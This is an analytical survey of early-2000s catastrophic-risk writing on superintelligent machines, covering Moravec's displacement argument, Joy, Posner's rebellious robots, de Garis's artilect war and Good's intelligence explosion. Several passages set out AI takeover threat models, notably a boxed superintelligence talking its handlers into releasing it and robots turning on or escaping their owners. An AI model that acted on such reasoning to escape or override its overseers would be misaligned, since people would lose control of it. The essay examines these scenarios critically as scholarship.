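# Superintelligent robots as a cause of human extinction in the catastrophic-risk literature of the early 2000s

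## Who was writing about human extinction, and what they meant by superintelligent robots

Superintelligent robots are hypothetical machines that would outthink people in practically every field. Between 1996 and 2008, a handful of scholars and technologists listed them among things that might end the human race, along with nuclear war, engineered disease, asteroids and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules). The phrase "superintelligent robots" comes from Richard Posner, an American appeals judge. Others wrote of superintelligence, ultraintelligent machines, or just computers. These writers disagreed about why the machines would be dangerous, and at least one had apparently not read most of the others.

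The literature was tiny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), counted three serious books and one major paper on threats to humanity's survival, and the paper was Bostrom's own. Adding the works that dealt with the machines more than with extinction brings the total to eight:

- John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, came first with *The End of the World* (1996), a catalogue of ways humanity might die out, joined to a statistical argument that the end may be closer than it looks.
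- In April 2000 Bill Joy, whom Brown and Duguid introduced in their reply as co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*, a warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could, in the summary of Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, make humans an endangered species.
- Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, tried to turn the subject into a field of study, with a definition, a classification and a rough ranking.
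- Sir Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote *Our Final Century* (2003) to tell general readers that new technology had put them in more danger than they realised.
- Posner (2004), in *Catastrophe*, brought in the economist's question of how to weigh the cost of preventing such disasters against the benefit.
- The inventor Ray Kurzweil, much the most hopeful of the group, extrapolated exponential trends in technology in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected a radical break before the middle of the century.
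- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, finished a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) that August, as an introduction to "Friendly AI", meaning machines whose makers have given them benevolent goals.
- That chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press volume in which Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković collected specialists' essays on natural and man-made dangers.

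Machines had a small place in the literature at the start, as Leslie's book shows. The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced the book's list of dangers in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). "Disasters connected with computers" is fourth among the man-made risks that Leslie thought people often overlooked, below an unwillingness to rear children. Leslie had several different computer disasters in mind, only one of which involved superintelligence. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an article published a month before the book, Leslie worried that computers helped control nuclear weapons, that important information systems might break down, and that artificial intelligence might overtake and replace people.

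Posner, a judge with no stake in the field, seems to have reached much the same worry as earlier writers largely on his own. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a commentary from the institute where Yudkowsky worked (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), notes that he seems to have known none of the earlier work on dangerous machines, including Joy's and Bostrom's, except an older book by Kurzweil. His agreement therefore lends some support to the worry, though less to the claim that such machines are coming, because he relied on Kurzweil for that.

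### Superintelligence, with or without a robot

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave the most careful definition of the period. It defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "vastly outperforms" the best human brains at nearly everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not unified enough to count as one intellect, and they are worse than a single person at many tasks. The scientific community cannot hold a conversation, for example.

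The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested that a "vastly" more intelligent machine would be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Speed alone might not produce such a machine. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight.

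None of these descriptions includes a body. Bostrom deliberately left open what a superintelligence runs on, which could be one computer, a network of them, or even brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Many people still said "robot", partly, it seems, because roboticists were among the first to make the forecast. One was Hans Moravec, whose predictions later writers often cited and who titled a 1999 book *Robot*. Joy listed robotics among the dangerous technologies, where a writer today would list artificial intelligence. Film must have contributed too. Dixon's article appeared under a headline about whether the future would be *Star Trek* or *Terminator*. Posner reasoned by comparing species, with humans in the position of chimpanzees, and a rival species is easier to picture with a body.

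A body matters most in arguments where machines and people compete for the same land and energy. Most of the other arguments don't require one, since a clever enough program could get people to act for it. Vinge described a thought experiment in which captors who think a million times more slowly than you do have locked you in your house with a limited data link to the outside. Over what feels to you like years, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Bostrom likewise thought that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able only to exchange text with its handlers, might persuade them to release it. Neither argument proves that a machine could escape this way, but anyone reassured by its lack of a body has to explain why the people around it would never do what it asked.

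### Extinction, collapse and subjugation

The writers often conflate three outcomes. In extinction, no humans are left. In collapse, people survive but lose civilisation, perhaps for a few centuries and perhaps for good. In subjugation, people live on in a world that machines run.

Posner's term, catastrophic risk, covers the first two. It means a risk of low or unknown probability whose worst case could end civilisation or the human race. Bostrom's term, existential risk, means a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This excludes a collapse from which humanity recovers, however horrible, but could include a stable and even comfortable servitude, because that would permanently limit humanity's future.

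Bostrom used "risk" in a subjective sense. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk of its day because the people deciding on the test could rely only on what was known then. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, for which there are no past cases to consult.

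Bostrom then sorted existential disasters into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life continues but never gets to develop further), "shrieks" (an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable) and "whimpers" (a slow, irreversible loss of what people value). He listed superintelligence with badly chosen goals as both a bang and a shriek. The programming error may be the same in both, but only the shriek leaves anyone alive. He named no thinking machine among the causes of a crunch. This seems right, because the computers most likely to cause a collapse are ordinary ones that stop working, as in Leslie's worry about information systems.

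Vinge wrote that extinction might not be "the scariest possibility", and pointed to the various ways humans treat animals.

Bostrom's definition is also odd in that it refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than to *Homo sapiens*. If robots replaced every human being and then flourished for a billion years, they would fit that description, and whether a disaster had occurred would depend on what their existence was worth. Leslie reported that several people in artificial intelligence thought it might be good if computers replaced all of us, since they would be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. He replied that nobody knows whether a computer, however smart, would be conscious and so have a life worth living. Posner suggested that turning people into nearly immortal "near-gods" might itself be a form of extinction, since we think of early hominids as having died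 out, not as having become us. In the ordinary sense of the word, extinction means that no humans are left, whatever has taken their place, so replacement by happy robots would also be extinction.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Most of these writers expected machines to pass human ability and keep going, and the standard reason comes from a short argument by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine, in Good's definition, far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity. The machine could therefore design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Chalmers later took the argument apart to see what it rests on. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

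1. People build a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human. This assumes that one can compare people and machines on a common scale of intelligence, and also that the method which yields a human-level machine is "extendible", so that improving the method yields a cleverer machine. Some methods aren't. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence all the time, and doing it better does not produce geniuses.
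2. Machine design is an intellectual task, so the new machine is a better designer than the people who built it. The assumption here is that skill at design goes along with intelligence in general.
3. Those people were good enough designers to build this machine, so a better designer can build one that surpasses it. For this there has to be room above: human intelligence must not already sit at a ceiling, or on a local peak with no easy way up.
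4. The next machine does the same, and so does the one after. This needs what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.
5. After enough rounds there is a superintelligence. The gains must add up to a large gap, and nothing must stop the process on the way, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

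The argument for an intelligence explosion depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, because better designers could keep making still better designers without causing an explosion. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if returns diminish, as Chalmers supposes, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines still improve in every generation but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the starting point.

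The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that defenders of the intelligence explosion have not justified their growth assumptions, because in most fields good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept doubling hardware capacity only by adding large amounts of labour and money. This is a serious problem for the argument for an explosion, although the doubling did continue for as long as the research effort grew. Bostrom had noted in 2003 that copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing once the hardware exists, which would make a research staff cheap to enlarge. Good's reasoning alone cannot establish whether research effort would grow faster than the problems get harder, which is an empirical question.

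Doubts that intelligence is a single quantity only partly weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers showed that the argument can use any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, provided that better programmers can write still better programmers. But people fear an explosion in the power to make weapons or take over the world, and it takes a further argument to show that this power would rise along with programming ability.

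Good's argument also leaves open how fast this would happen, so some writers added a separate argument about speed. If computers double in speed for every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves computers, they work twice as fast after each doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers pointed out that physical limits would cut the series short. Still, this kind of reasoning is behind the idea that the last stage could be very quick, and Bostrom thought it might take only days. Posner gave no figure but agreed with Kurzweil that a computer that reached human level would "necessarily roar past it".

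Good opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His famous sentence about "the last invention that man need ever make" ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can stay in charge of it. Vinge quoted the condition in 1993 and complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing consequences; Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The writers of the 2000s who expected the worst in effect gave three answers to what happens when the condition fails. The first is displacement, in which superior machines crowd people out of the resources they live on without any intent to kill. Moravec welcomed this and Joy dreaded it. The second, Posner's, is rebellion, in which the machines stop accepting orders and turn on their makers. The third, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, is a misprogrammed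 goal, which a machine would pursue exactly as specified until people died as a result.

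## Moravec and Joy: humans displaced by superior robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his book *Robot* (1999) that robots would crowd people off the Earth much as one group of animals crowds out another. Joy (2000) quoted the central passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*.

Moravec argued that a species is usually eliminated when it meets a superior competitor. His example was the marsupials of South America, which included pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers and lived there while the continent was cut off from North America. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two continents, placental mammals came down from the north with slightly more effective metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems. Within a few thousand years, they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials.

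Moravec then applied it to an economy in which robots do every kind of work better and more cheaply than people, and nothing restrains the market. Robot-run industries would compete for the matter, energy and space they need to grow, driving up the price of all three. Hardly anyone would pay for human labour any more, so people would eventually be unable to afford the necessities of life and would be, in his words, "squeezed out of existence".

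The robots could displace people without disliking or even noticing them. Their industries bid against one another and, in Moravec's word, "incidentally" raise the prices. Kindness in some of the robots would not help much. A company that left good farmland to people out of sympathy would grow more slowly than a rival that covered the same land with solar panels, and the rival would come to own a growing share of the economy. Preventing this would require restraining every company at once.

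Moravec noted that real markets are not completely free, because governments tax them. He thought taxes on robot labour could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while, but he expected the robots to succeed us in the end.

### The comparison with marsupials

The writer Kevin Kelly disputed the biology in April 2000, at a Stanford conference where Moravec, Joy and Ray Kurzweil also took part. He argued in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that replacement is very rare in nature. Most new species fit in among the existing ones, since it is easier to invent a new niche than to take over an occupied one, and most extinctions have other causes, such as climate change or comets. Among the marsupials, opossums survived the encounter and spread north, and some now live in Canada.

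Kelly's point counts against Moravec's general rule about species, but Moravec also mentioned in passing a better example, the countless species that humans have harmed. People who drain a marsh to grow wheat harm the frogs by taking their land, without competing for the frogs' niche. Robot industries could take land in the same way, even if their own niche was new.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that marsupials never controlled placental mammals, whereas robots would begin as human property. People would hold the shares in the robot companies, write the laws that govern them, and decide, at least at first, what the robots wanted. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993) remarks that enslaving a human being takes force and constant vigilance, whereas a robot "can be constructed to enjoy the role".

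Another objection, from economics, is that people could still earn a living by trading with the robots. Suppose that in an hour a robot can make 100 machine parts or carry out 20 repairs, while a person can make one part or carry out one repair. The robot is better at both, but it gives up five parts for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the person does a repair in exchange for three parts, both gain. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it means that even someone who is worse at everything has something worth selling.

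Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Nobody will pay a person more for the repair than it costs to run a robot for the three minutes it would need to do the same job. If robots are cheap to build and run, that could be less than the price of the land and energy needed to feed the person, who would then starve despite having a comparative advantage in repairs. Something like this happened to farm horses. They could still pull a plough just as well after the tractor arrived, but farmers got rid of most of them because their work was now worth less than their feed.

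A person who owns enough land to live on can refuse to trade with the robots and go on farming, and gets richer if robot companies bid up the price of land. Moravec's claim that humans would be priced out therefore applies to people who have only their labour to sell. That is most people, but the argument still depends on who owns the land and the companies, and on whether those who own nothing can tax those who do.

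### How long human ownership would last

Before he wrote *Robot*, Moravec worried in *The Age of Robots* about nearly the opposite of high prices. Robots might fill warehouses with cheap goods that nobody could buy, because nobody had a wage. He pointed out that automation replaces workers, but that owners stay owners "unless they sell out", and can live on their dividends. The majority, who own little, would vote for a share. He suggested that the US government could use social security to provide it, paying pensions out of taxes on robot companies and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

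Robots would not have the vote. To keep the companies paying, people would write the law into their software, in an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's rules for his fictional robots. Such a company would have no wish to cheat. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against any that went wrong, and anti-trust clauses would make overgrown companies split up.

The same essay contains several reasons to think this would not last. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away. Companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Moravec was writing about shoppers, but voters have the same psychology, and the arrangement depends on how they vote.

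The way out he took most seriously was through space. Companies would move their research there because energy is plentiful and taxes are low. If a parent company failed, its research division would have no owners or customers on Earth. It would redesign itself freely, and the laws in its software would matter less with each revision. Many such divisions would compete, and their neighbours would probably consume any that fell behind for their materials.

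In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Charles Platt suggested to Moravec that the system of laws and police clauses seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that writing the laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He expected the machines in space to quickly outstrip those on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". In his timetable, the comfortable retirement begins around 2050 and the expansion into space comes in 2100 or later, so the laws might protect people for a few generations.

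Moravec has since given up part of the scheme. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him at 77, reports that he had expected advanced artificial intelligence to consist of modules, with people coding each function. Modern neural networks develop their abilities from data instead, and he now thinks people can't hope to bind machines whose abilities they didn't write. Human ownership and taxes could survive this change, but he had counted on built-in law to make the companies want to obey. Without it, people have to rely on punishing companies that are cleverer than they are.

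### What Joy added

Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until he met Kurzweil in 1998 and read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled him most turned out to be a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

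Kaczynski argued that if machines could do everything better than people, people would let them make more and more decisions because the machines decided better. He did not expect people to deliberately hand over power, or the machines to seize it. As society grew more complicated, people would eventually become unable to make the decisions that kept it running, and would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

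Kaczynski's argument fills a gap in Moravec's. Moravec relied on voters to restrain the robot companies, but Kaczynski described how voters could keep all their legal powers and still be too dependent on machines to use them. Moravec himself had expected, in *The Universal Robot* (1991), that robots would become indispensable while slowly developing purposes of their own.

Dependence on machines would not by itself cause extinction. A city can't turn off its water supply, yet hardly anyone fears it. Dependence is dangerous only if the machines' decisions go against people, and Kaczynski declined to guess whether they would. His passage shows at most that if something else made the machines harmful, people might no longer be able to turn them off.

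He also considered what would happen if people kept control. A tiny elite would run the large systems and would no longer need anybody else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the masses; a humane one might use propaganda or other means to reduce the birth rate until they died out; a soft-hearted one might look after them like domestic animals. This challenges Moravec's hope that the majority would vote itself a pension. Voters have had some power over the rich partly because the rich needed workers and soldiers, and the owners of capable robots would need neither. Making up for that would take strong institutions or owners who obeyed the law on principle.

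Joy added that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (molecule-sized robots) can all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many", and quickly get out of control. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that a message that copies itself without limit can bring a network down. An organism or robot that copied itself without limit would do damage in the physical world.

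Joy also thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would enable individuals and small groups to cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activities. The new technologies would require knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials, and Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He was more worried because companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

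Knowledge-enabled mass destruction fits engineered disease much better than it fits superintelligent robots. Joy's model for it was Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a plague. The argument Joy took from Moravec has no such villain, only companies going about their business. Self-replication fits robots better, but Joy was too quick to call it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species. Unlike a germ, which finds what it needs in its host, a robot needs chips and motors, and the mines and factories that supply them, so it could copy itself only if robots already ran a good deal of industry. Moravec described that situation, and it would take a long time to arrive.

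Moravec replied to Joy at the Stanford conference. In his talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he compared society's defences to an immune system. He argued that the knowledge of how to make dynamite is everywhere, but society has developed ways of dealing with the occasional person who misuses it. If somebody released an engineered disease, a thousand times as many people would work against it as had made it. People could also escape such diseases by becoming "non-biological", but Joy was afraid of losing the biological part of humanity. Moravec's comparison also assumes that the defenders are stronger than the attacker. They probably would be against a lone terrorist, but only other robots could defend against robots that outdid people at everything, and people would again have to rely on Moravec's police clauses.

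### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil's answer to displacement was that people would join the machines. By Joy's account, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes a utopia in which humans gain near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace the idea to both Moravec and Kurzweil, who thought that people could match superintelligent machines only by moving their minds onto machine hardware. If everybody did so, no slower, poorer species would remain for the robots to crowd out.

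*The Universal Robot* describes how a person might move their mind into a computer. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and simulates it on a computer. Once the simulation matches, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on the machine. The patient can now think ten thousand times faster and makes further improvements. Old friends complain that the patient has become more like the machines than like a human.

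Joy thought the friends would be right. If we download ourselves into our technology, he asked, what are the chances that we will still be ourselves, or even human? Over dinner, he put his worries to Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and we would get used to them. Kurzweil quoted Hillis in his book as saying that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200.

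Hillis may well have been right about how merging would feel, but gradual change offers little comfort about displacement. The marsupials were displaced over a few thousand years. Kaczynski's drift into dependence is also gradual, and each step looks sensible at the time. Slow change gives people more opportunity to notice that something is wrong, but only if they don't get used to it first.

Merging would rescue only the people who merged and then kept up. Anyone who declined would be in the same position as before, with merged humans as extra competitors. Moravec saw this, and proposed that people who wanted to exceed certain biological limits should renounce their legal standing as humans and leave Earth, with a severance payment large enough to set them up in space. Competition would also keep changing merged people after they stopped being recognisable, because if the remaining human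 parts of the mind slowed it down, there would be pressure to replace them. Humans in the ordinary sense would then be extinct, and Kurzweil's reply is best understood as a reason to accept that outcome.

### Moravec's heirs

Moravec was not troubled by the prospect of robots displacing humans. He argued in *The Universal Robot* that humans inherit information through both DNA and culture, and that culture already carries far more of it. A fully intelligent robot would carry on the culture without the biology, so robots would be "the children of our minds". When Platt referred to the machines bringing about our demise, Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." He said the robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

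Robots displacing humans would differ from children replacing their parents, because children do not usually kill their parents by outbidding them for food, and human beings remain after the parents die. The comparison also works only if the robots inherit something worth passing on. Moravec believed that they would share human goals and values. Yet in *The Age of Robots* he wrote that among the machines in space "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", which suggests that they would keep human values only where those values helped them to compete. He expected decency to be one of these values, because trustworthy machines would find it easier to make deals. This gives machines a reason to treat one another well, but much less reason to be decent to humans, who would have little to offer in a deal.

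According to Platt, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Decades later, in the 2026 interview, Moravec still regarded humans' replacement by robots as a natural succession of generations with nothing evil about it, although Huxiu reports that he now allows for an Oedipal conflict at the end, in which the robots turn on their human parents.

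### De Garis's war between humans

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicted that people who share Joy's horror and people who share Moravec's enthusiasm would fight a war late in the twenty-first century that would kill billions. De Garis, who was himself trying to build artificial brains, called the coming machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and expected them to be trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. The "Cosmists" would regard building them almost as a religious duty. The "Terrans" would oppose it, fearing that artilects might one day see humans as pests and wipe them out.

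War follows because the Terrans cannot resist artilects once they exist, and so have to strike while their opponents are still human. Killing a few million Cosmists would seem justified to them if it saved billions of people. The Cosmists can anticipate this reasoning and arm themselves in advance. The scenario requires only that many people believe somebody will soon build a superintelligent machine, even if nobody does.

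De Garis thinks Kurzweil's merger would make matters worse. Some "Cyborgs" would hope to avoid the conflict by turning everyone into an artilect, but Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect. Seeing more and more Cyborgs in daily life would lead the Terrans to launch their first strike sooner.

De Garis had little evidence for his figure of billions of deaths. He extrapolated from the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has continued it. He also asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they usually split between 40/60 and 60/40. This suggests that the question could divide people. But ambivalent people seldom start exterminations, and de Garis noticed that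 most of his audience members, like himself, were highly ambivalent.

Two of the arguments Joy collected also give reasons to doubt that the war would happen. If change comes as gradually as Hillis expected, the Terrans may never have a clear last moment to strike. And if people come to depend on machines as Kaczynski described, the Terrans would be attacking the systems that feed them. A peaceful separation is also possible. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noted that de Garis, like Moravec, had imagined the machine-builders escaping into space and leaving Earth to everyone else. Moravec thought this arrangement would be stable only for a time.

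Even a war that killed billions would leave survivors. It would lead to extinction only if the Cosmists won and built their artilects, and the artilects then exterminated humanity, as the Terrans had feared.

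## Posner: robots that stop obeying

In *Catastrophe*, Posner warned that robots that start out taking orders from people may one day refuse. Moravec's robots, by contrast, never turn on anyone, and de Garis's Terrans only suspect that artilects might. Posner gave artificial intelligence little attention in the book, and his argument has gaps.

In a passage that MIRI reproduces, Posner wrote that robots with human intelligence might be "decades, not centuries" away, and that more intelligent ones might soon follow. He relied on Kurzweil for the claim that a computer that reached human intelligence would surpass it. People might then become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", and the robots might have as little use and regard for us as we have for other primates. Posner thought a robot would not need consciousness or emotions to do great damage. The robots, "unless carefully programmed",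 might prove "indiscriminately destructive and turn on their creators".

Posner wrote that the robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us" (quoted in Rosen, *Risky Business*, 2004). They would enslave us with mind-control technologies that removed any possibility of revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*, where machines farm people for energy and keep their minds busy with a simulated world. Only killing us would be extinction, but mind control would make enslavement permanent, because people who couldn't even want to revolt would never regain their freedom.

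Posner qualifies nearly every step of the argument with "may" or "might". This suits his idea of a catastrophic risk, which includes risks of unknown probability. It also makes him hard to refute, since a critic would have to show that one of the steps can't happen, but it gives readers little idea of how much to worry. Suppose disaster requires four things: the machines arrive, they far surpass us, they come to want something that harms us, and nobody manages to stop them. If each has an even chance once the one before has happened, the chance of disaster is 1 in 16, but if each has a one in ten chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Bostrom (2009) observed that Posner gave no figure even for human extinction from all causes together, calling the risk only "significant".

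### The comparison with chimpanzees

The economist David Friedman had already compared people to chimpanzees two years before Posner's book came out. Friedman (2002), in a draft of *Future Imperfect* that grew out of a law-school seminar on future technologies, started from Kurzweil's estimate that computers would match human intelligence in about thirty years. He reasoned that if computers then kept improving at the same rate and people did not, within another ten years we would share the planet with beings at least as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. In a passage from the published book of 2008, which he quotes in *Thoughts on AI catastrophe*, Friedman estimated that computers that double in power every year or two would be something like a hundred times as smart as we are. That would make us "chimpanzees, perhaps gerbils", he wrote, and we "had better hope that our new masters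 like pets".

Over ten years, computing power grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years, about a hundredfold if it doubles every eighteen months, and 1,024-fold if it doubles every year. But a hundred times the computing power may not mean a hundred times the intelligence. A program that thinks as well as a person, running on hardware a hundred times as fast, could do a century's thinking in a year. That is only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, and it would not put us in the chimpanzee's position. Friedman now says that we have no good way of knowing how much smarter a mind would get as its hardware improved. Posner's version of the argument has the same gap, since a computer can quickly pass the human level without getting as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees.

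However, the robots might not need to be that far ahead. An opponent who thinks a hundred times as fast as you gets more than three months to plan for each of your days. That could be enough to win most contests, even if the opponent never has an idea you couldn't have had yourself.

Posner's phrase about "use and regard" suggests that if robots did get that far ahead, they would be indifferent to us. People treat chimpanzees this way. They clear forests for timber and farmland, hunt some of the animals for meat, put a few in zoos, and otherwise hardly think about them. A species can die out from such treatment even though nobody hates it. If this is what Posner had in mind, his argument is close to Moravec's, in which robots take what people need without noticing them.

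Indifference doesn't fit his list of outcomes very well, though. Robots that could build better workers would have little reason to enslave people. Farming people for energy, as the machines do in *The Matrix*, would produce no net gain, because a human body gives off no more energy than it gets from its food. Robots would keep people in zoos only if they found them interesting enough to feed. Indifferent robots could still kill people who were in their way. Robots might also kill in self-defence, because people might be able to switch them off, at least in the early years. Chimpanzees have never posed that kind of threat to humanity, so in this respect the comparison understates the danger.

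The comparison works best as an illustration of power. Whether any wild chimpanzees are left in 2100 depends mostly on what people decide, and the chimpanzees can do nothing about it. But the stronger species won't necessarily decide against the weaker one. Gerbils, to use Friedman's example, are much less intelligent than chimpanzees, yet people feed many of them regularly because they enjoy keeping small animals. We therefore can't predict how robots would treat us from how intelligent they will be, because we would need to know what they want.

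Chimpanzees also had no say in what humans want, whereas people will build the robots and can try to choose what the robots want. Moravec's comparison with marsupials has the same problem. Posner partly answered it with the words "unless carefully programmed", which limit his warning to cases where the programming is careless or fails.

Friedman thinks the programming might succeed. Most people are reluctant to kill or rob members of their own group, and some extend this to animals, so designers might be able to build a machine that counts humans as part of its group. But he worries that we would be safe only if every powerful machine were like this. A machine could be considerate towards other machines and still care nothing for us, which he says is how most humans feel about most animals. He suspects that the best we could do is to have friendly machines on our side and ensure that the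 others would lose more than they gained by attacking us.

### Why a robot would rebel

Posner held that a robot can be destructive without being conscious. By MIRI's account, he also worried that self-aware robots would reconsider their goals and refuse to go on being "bossed around by a dumber species". These claims seem hard to reconcile, because resenting a stupid master requires feeling, and a machine without consciousness doesn't feel anything.

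One problem is that Posner treated two dangers as one. An indiscriminately destructive robot isn't rebelling, just as a landmine isn't rebelling when it kills whoever steps on it. A robot that turns on its creators has singled them out. To do that, it must have some aim that its orders interfere with, represent itself as something that receives orders, and be able to plan around the people who give them.

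None of this clearly requires consciousness. A chess program protects its queen without fearing its loss, and a robot could plan to escape its owners without resenting them. Such a robot would be "self-aware" only in the sense that its plans included itself. Posner's two claims are therefore consistent if his rebellious robots merely behave as though they minded.

But without the feelings, Posner loses his explanation of why robots would rebel. Pride can explain why a clever person hates working for a fool, but if a machine has no pride, its owner's stupidity only makes rebellion easier and gives no reason for it. Even people often don't rebel when they are cleverer than whoever gives the orders. New parents get up at three in the morning when a baby demands it because they want the baby to be well. Moravec thought designers could make a robot that enjoyed serving in much the same way.

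It is also unclear why becoming self-aware would lead a robot to change its goals. It would have to judge them by a standard that came from something else it wanted. A robot that wanted above all to obey would still want to obey after reflecting on its goals. Teenagers reject some of what their parents taught them because they have appetites and ambitions that their parents didn't give them. A robot would be in a similar position if its makers had given it conflicting aims, or had unknowingly given it aims they didn't intend.

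Friedman's draft gives reasons to think this could happen. He argued that people don't need to understand a mind to build one, since evolution produced ours without any understanding. Programmers could let many versions of a program vary at random, keep whichever performed best, and repeat this a very large number of times. Careful programming, in Posner's sense, would then be difficult, because nobody would have written the robot's goals. The programmers would know that the winning program did well on their tests, but they might not know its goals.

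His other possibility was to scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The resulting machine would think it was that person. Posner's rebellion makes complete sense here, because the machine would have human pride and a human dislike of being owned. It might also have ordinary grievances. Friedman imagined an artificial intelligence that gets a second computer to copy itself onto by promising that the copy will work twelve hours a day without pay for a year. The copy might well feel that it had never agreed to this. Such a machine would be dangerous for the same reasons an enslaved person is, and its owners could avoid the danger by not enslaving it.

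In *Thoughts on AI catastrophe*, Friedman also allows that machines that are not copies of people might have no will unless designers add one, perhaps with great difficulty. Such machines would be "natural slaves" that answered questions and carried out tasks but had no objectives of their own, and people could use them for protection against any machine that did have a will. He doesn't expect this, because a machine that can set goals and make decisions has too many advantages.

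The most plausible way for Posner's robots to become capable of disobedience seems to be that their owners let them decide more for themselves. An owner who wants a robot to run a factory for a month without supervision has to let it make many decisions, some of which the owner would have made differently. Competition would push owners to give robots more and more of this freedom. The robots would then have the independence they need to rebel, although they would still need a reason to use it against people.

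### Robots as a scientific accident

Posner sorted possible catastrophes into four classes: natural ones, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made ones, and intentional ones. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, describes the third class as the unintended consequences of productive human activity. He also lists the case Posner examined in detail from each class: asteroid impacts, a particle-accelerator accident, global warming and bioterrorism. Posner classed robots with the scientific accidents, alongside accelerators and nanotechnology, but did not examine them in detail because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat.

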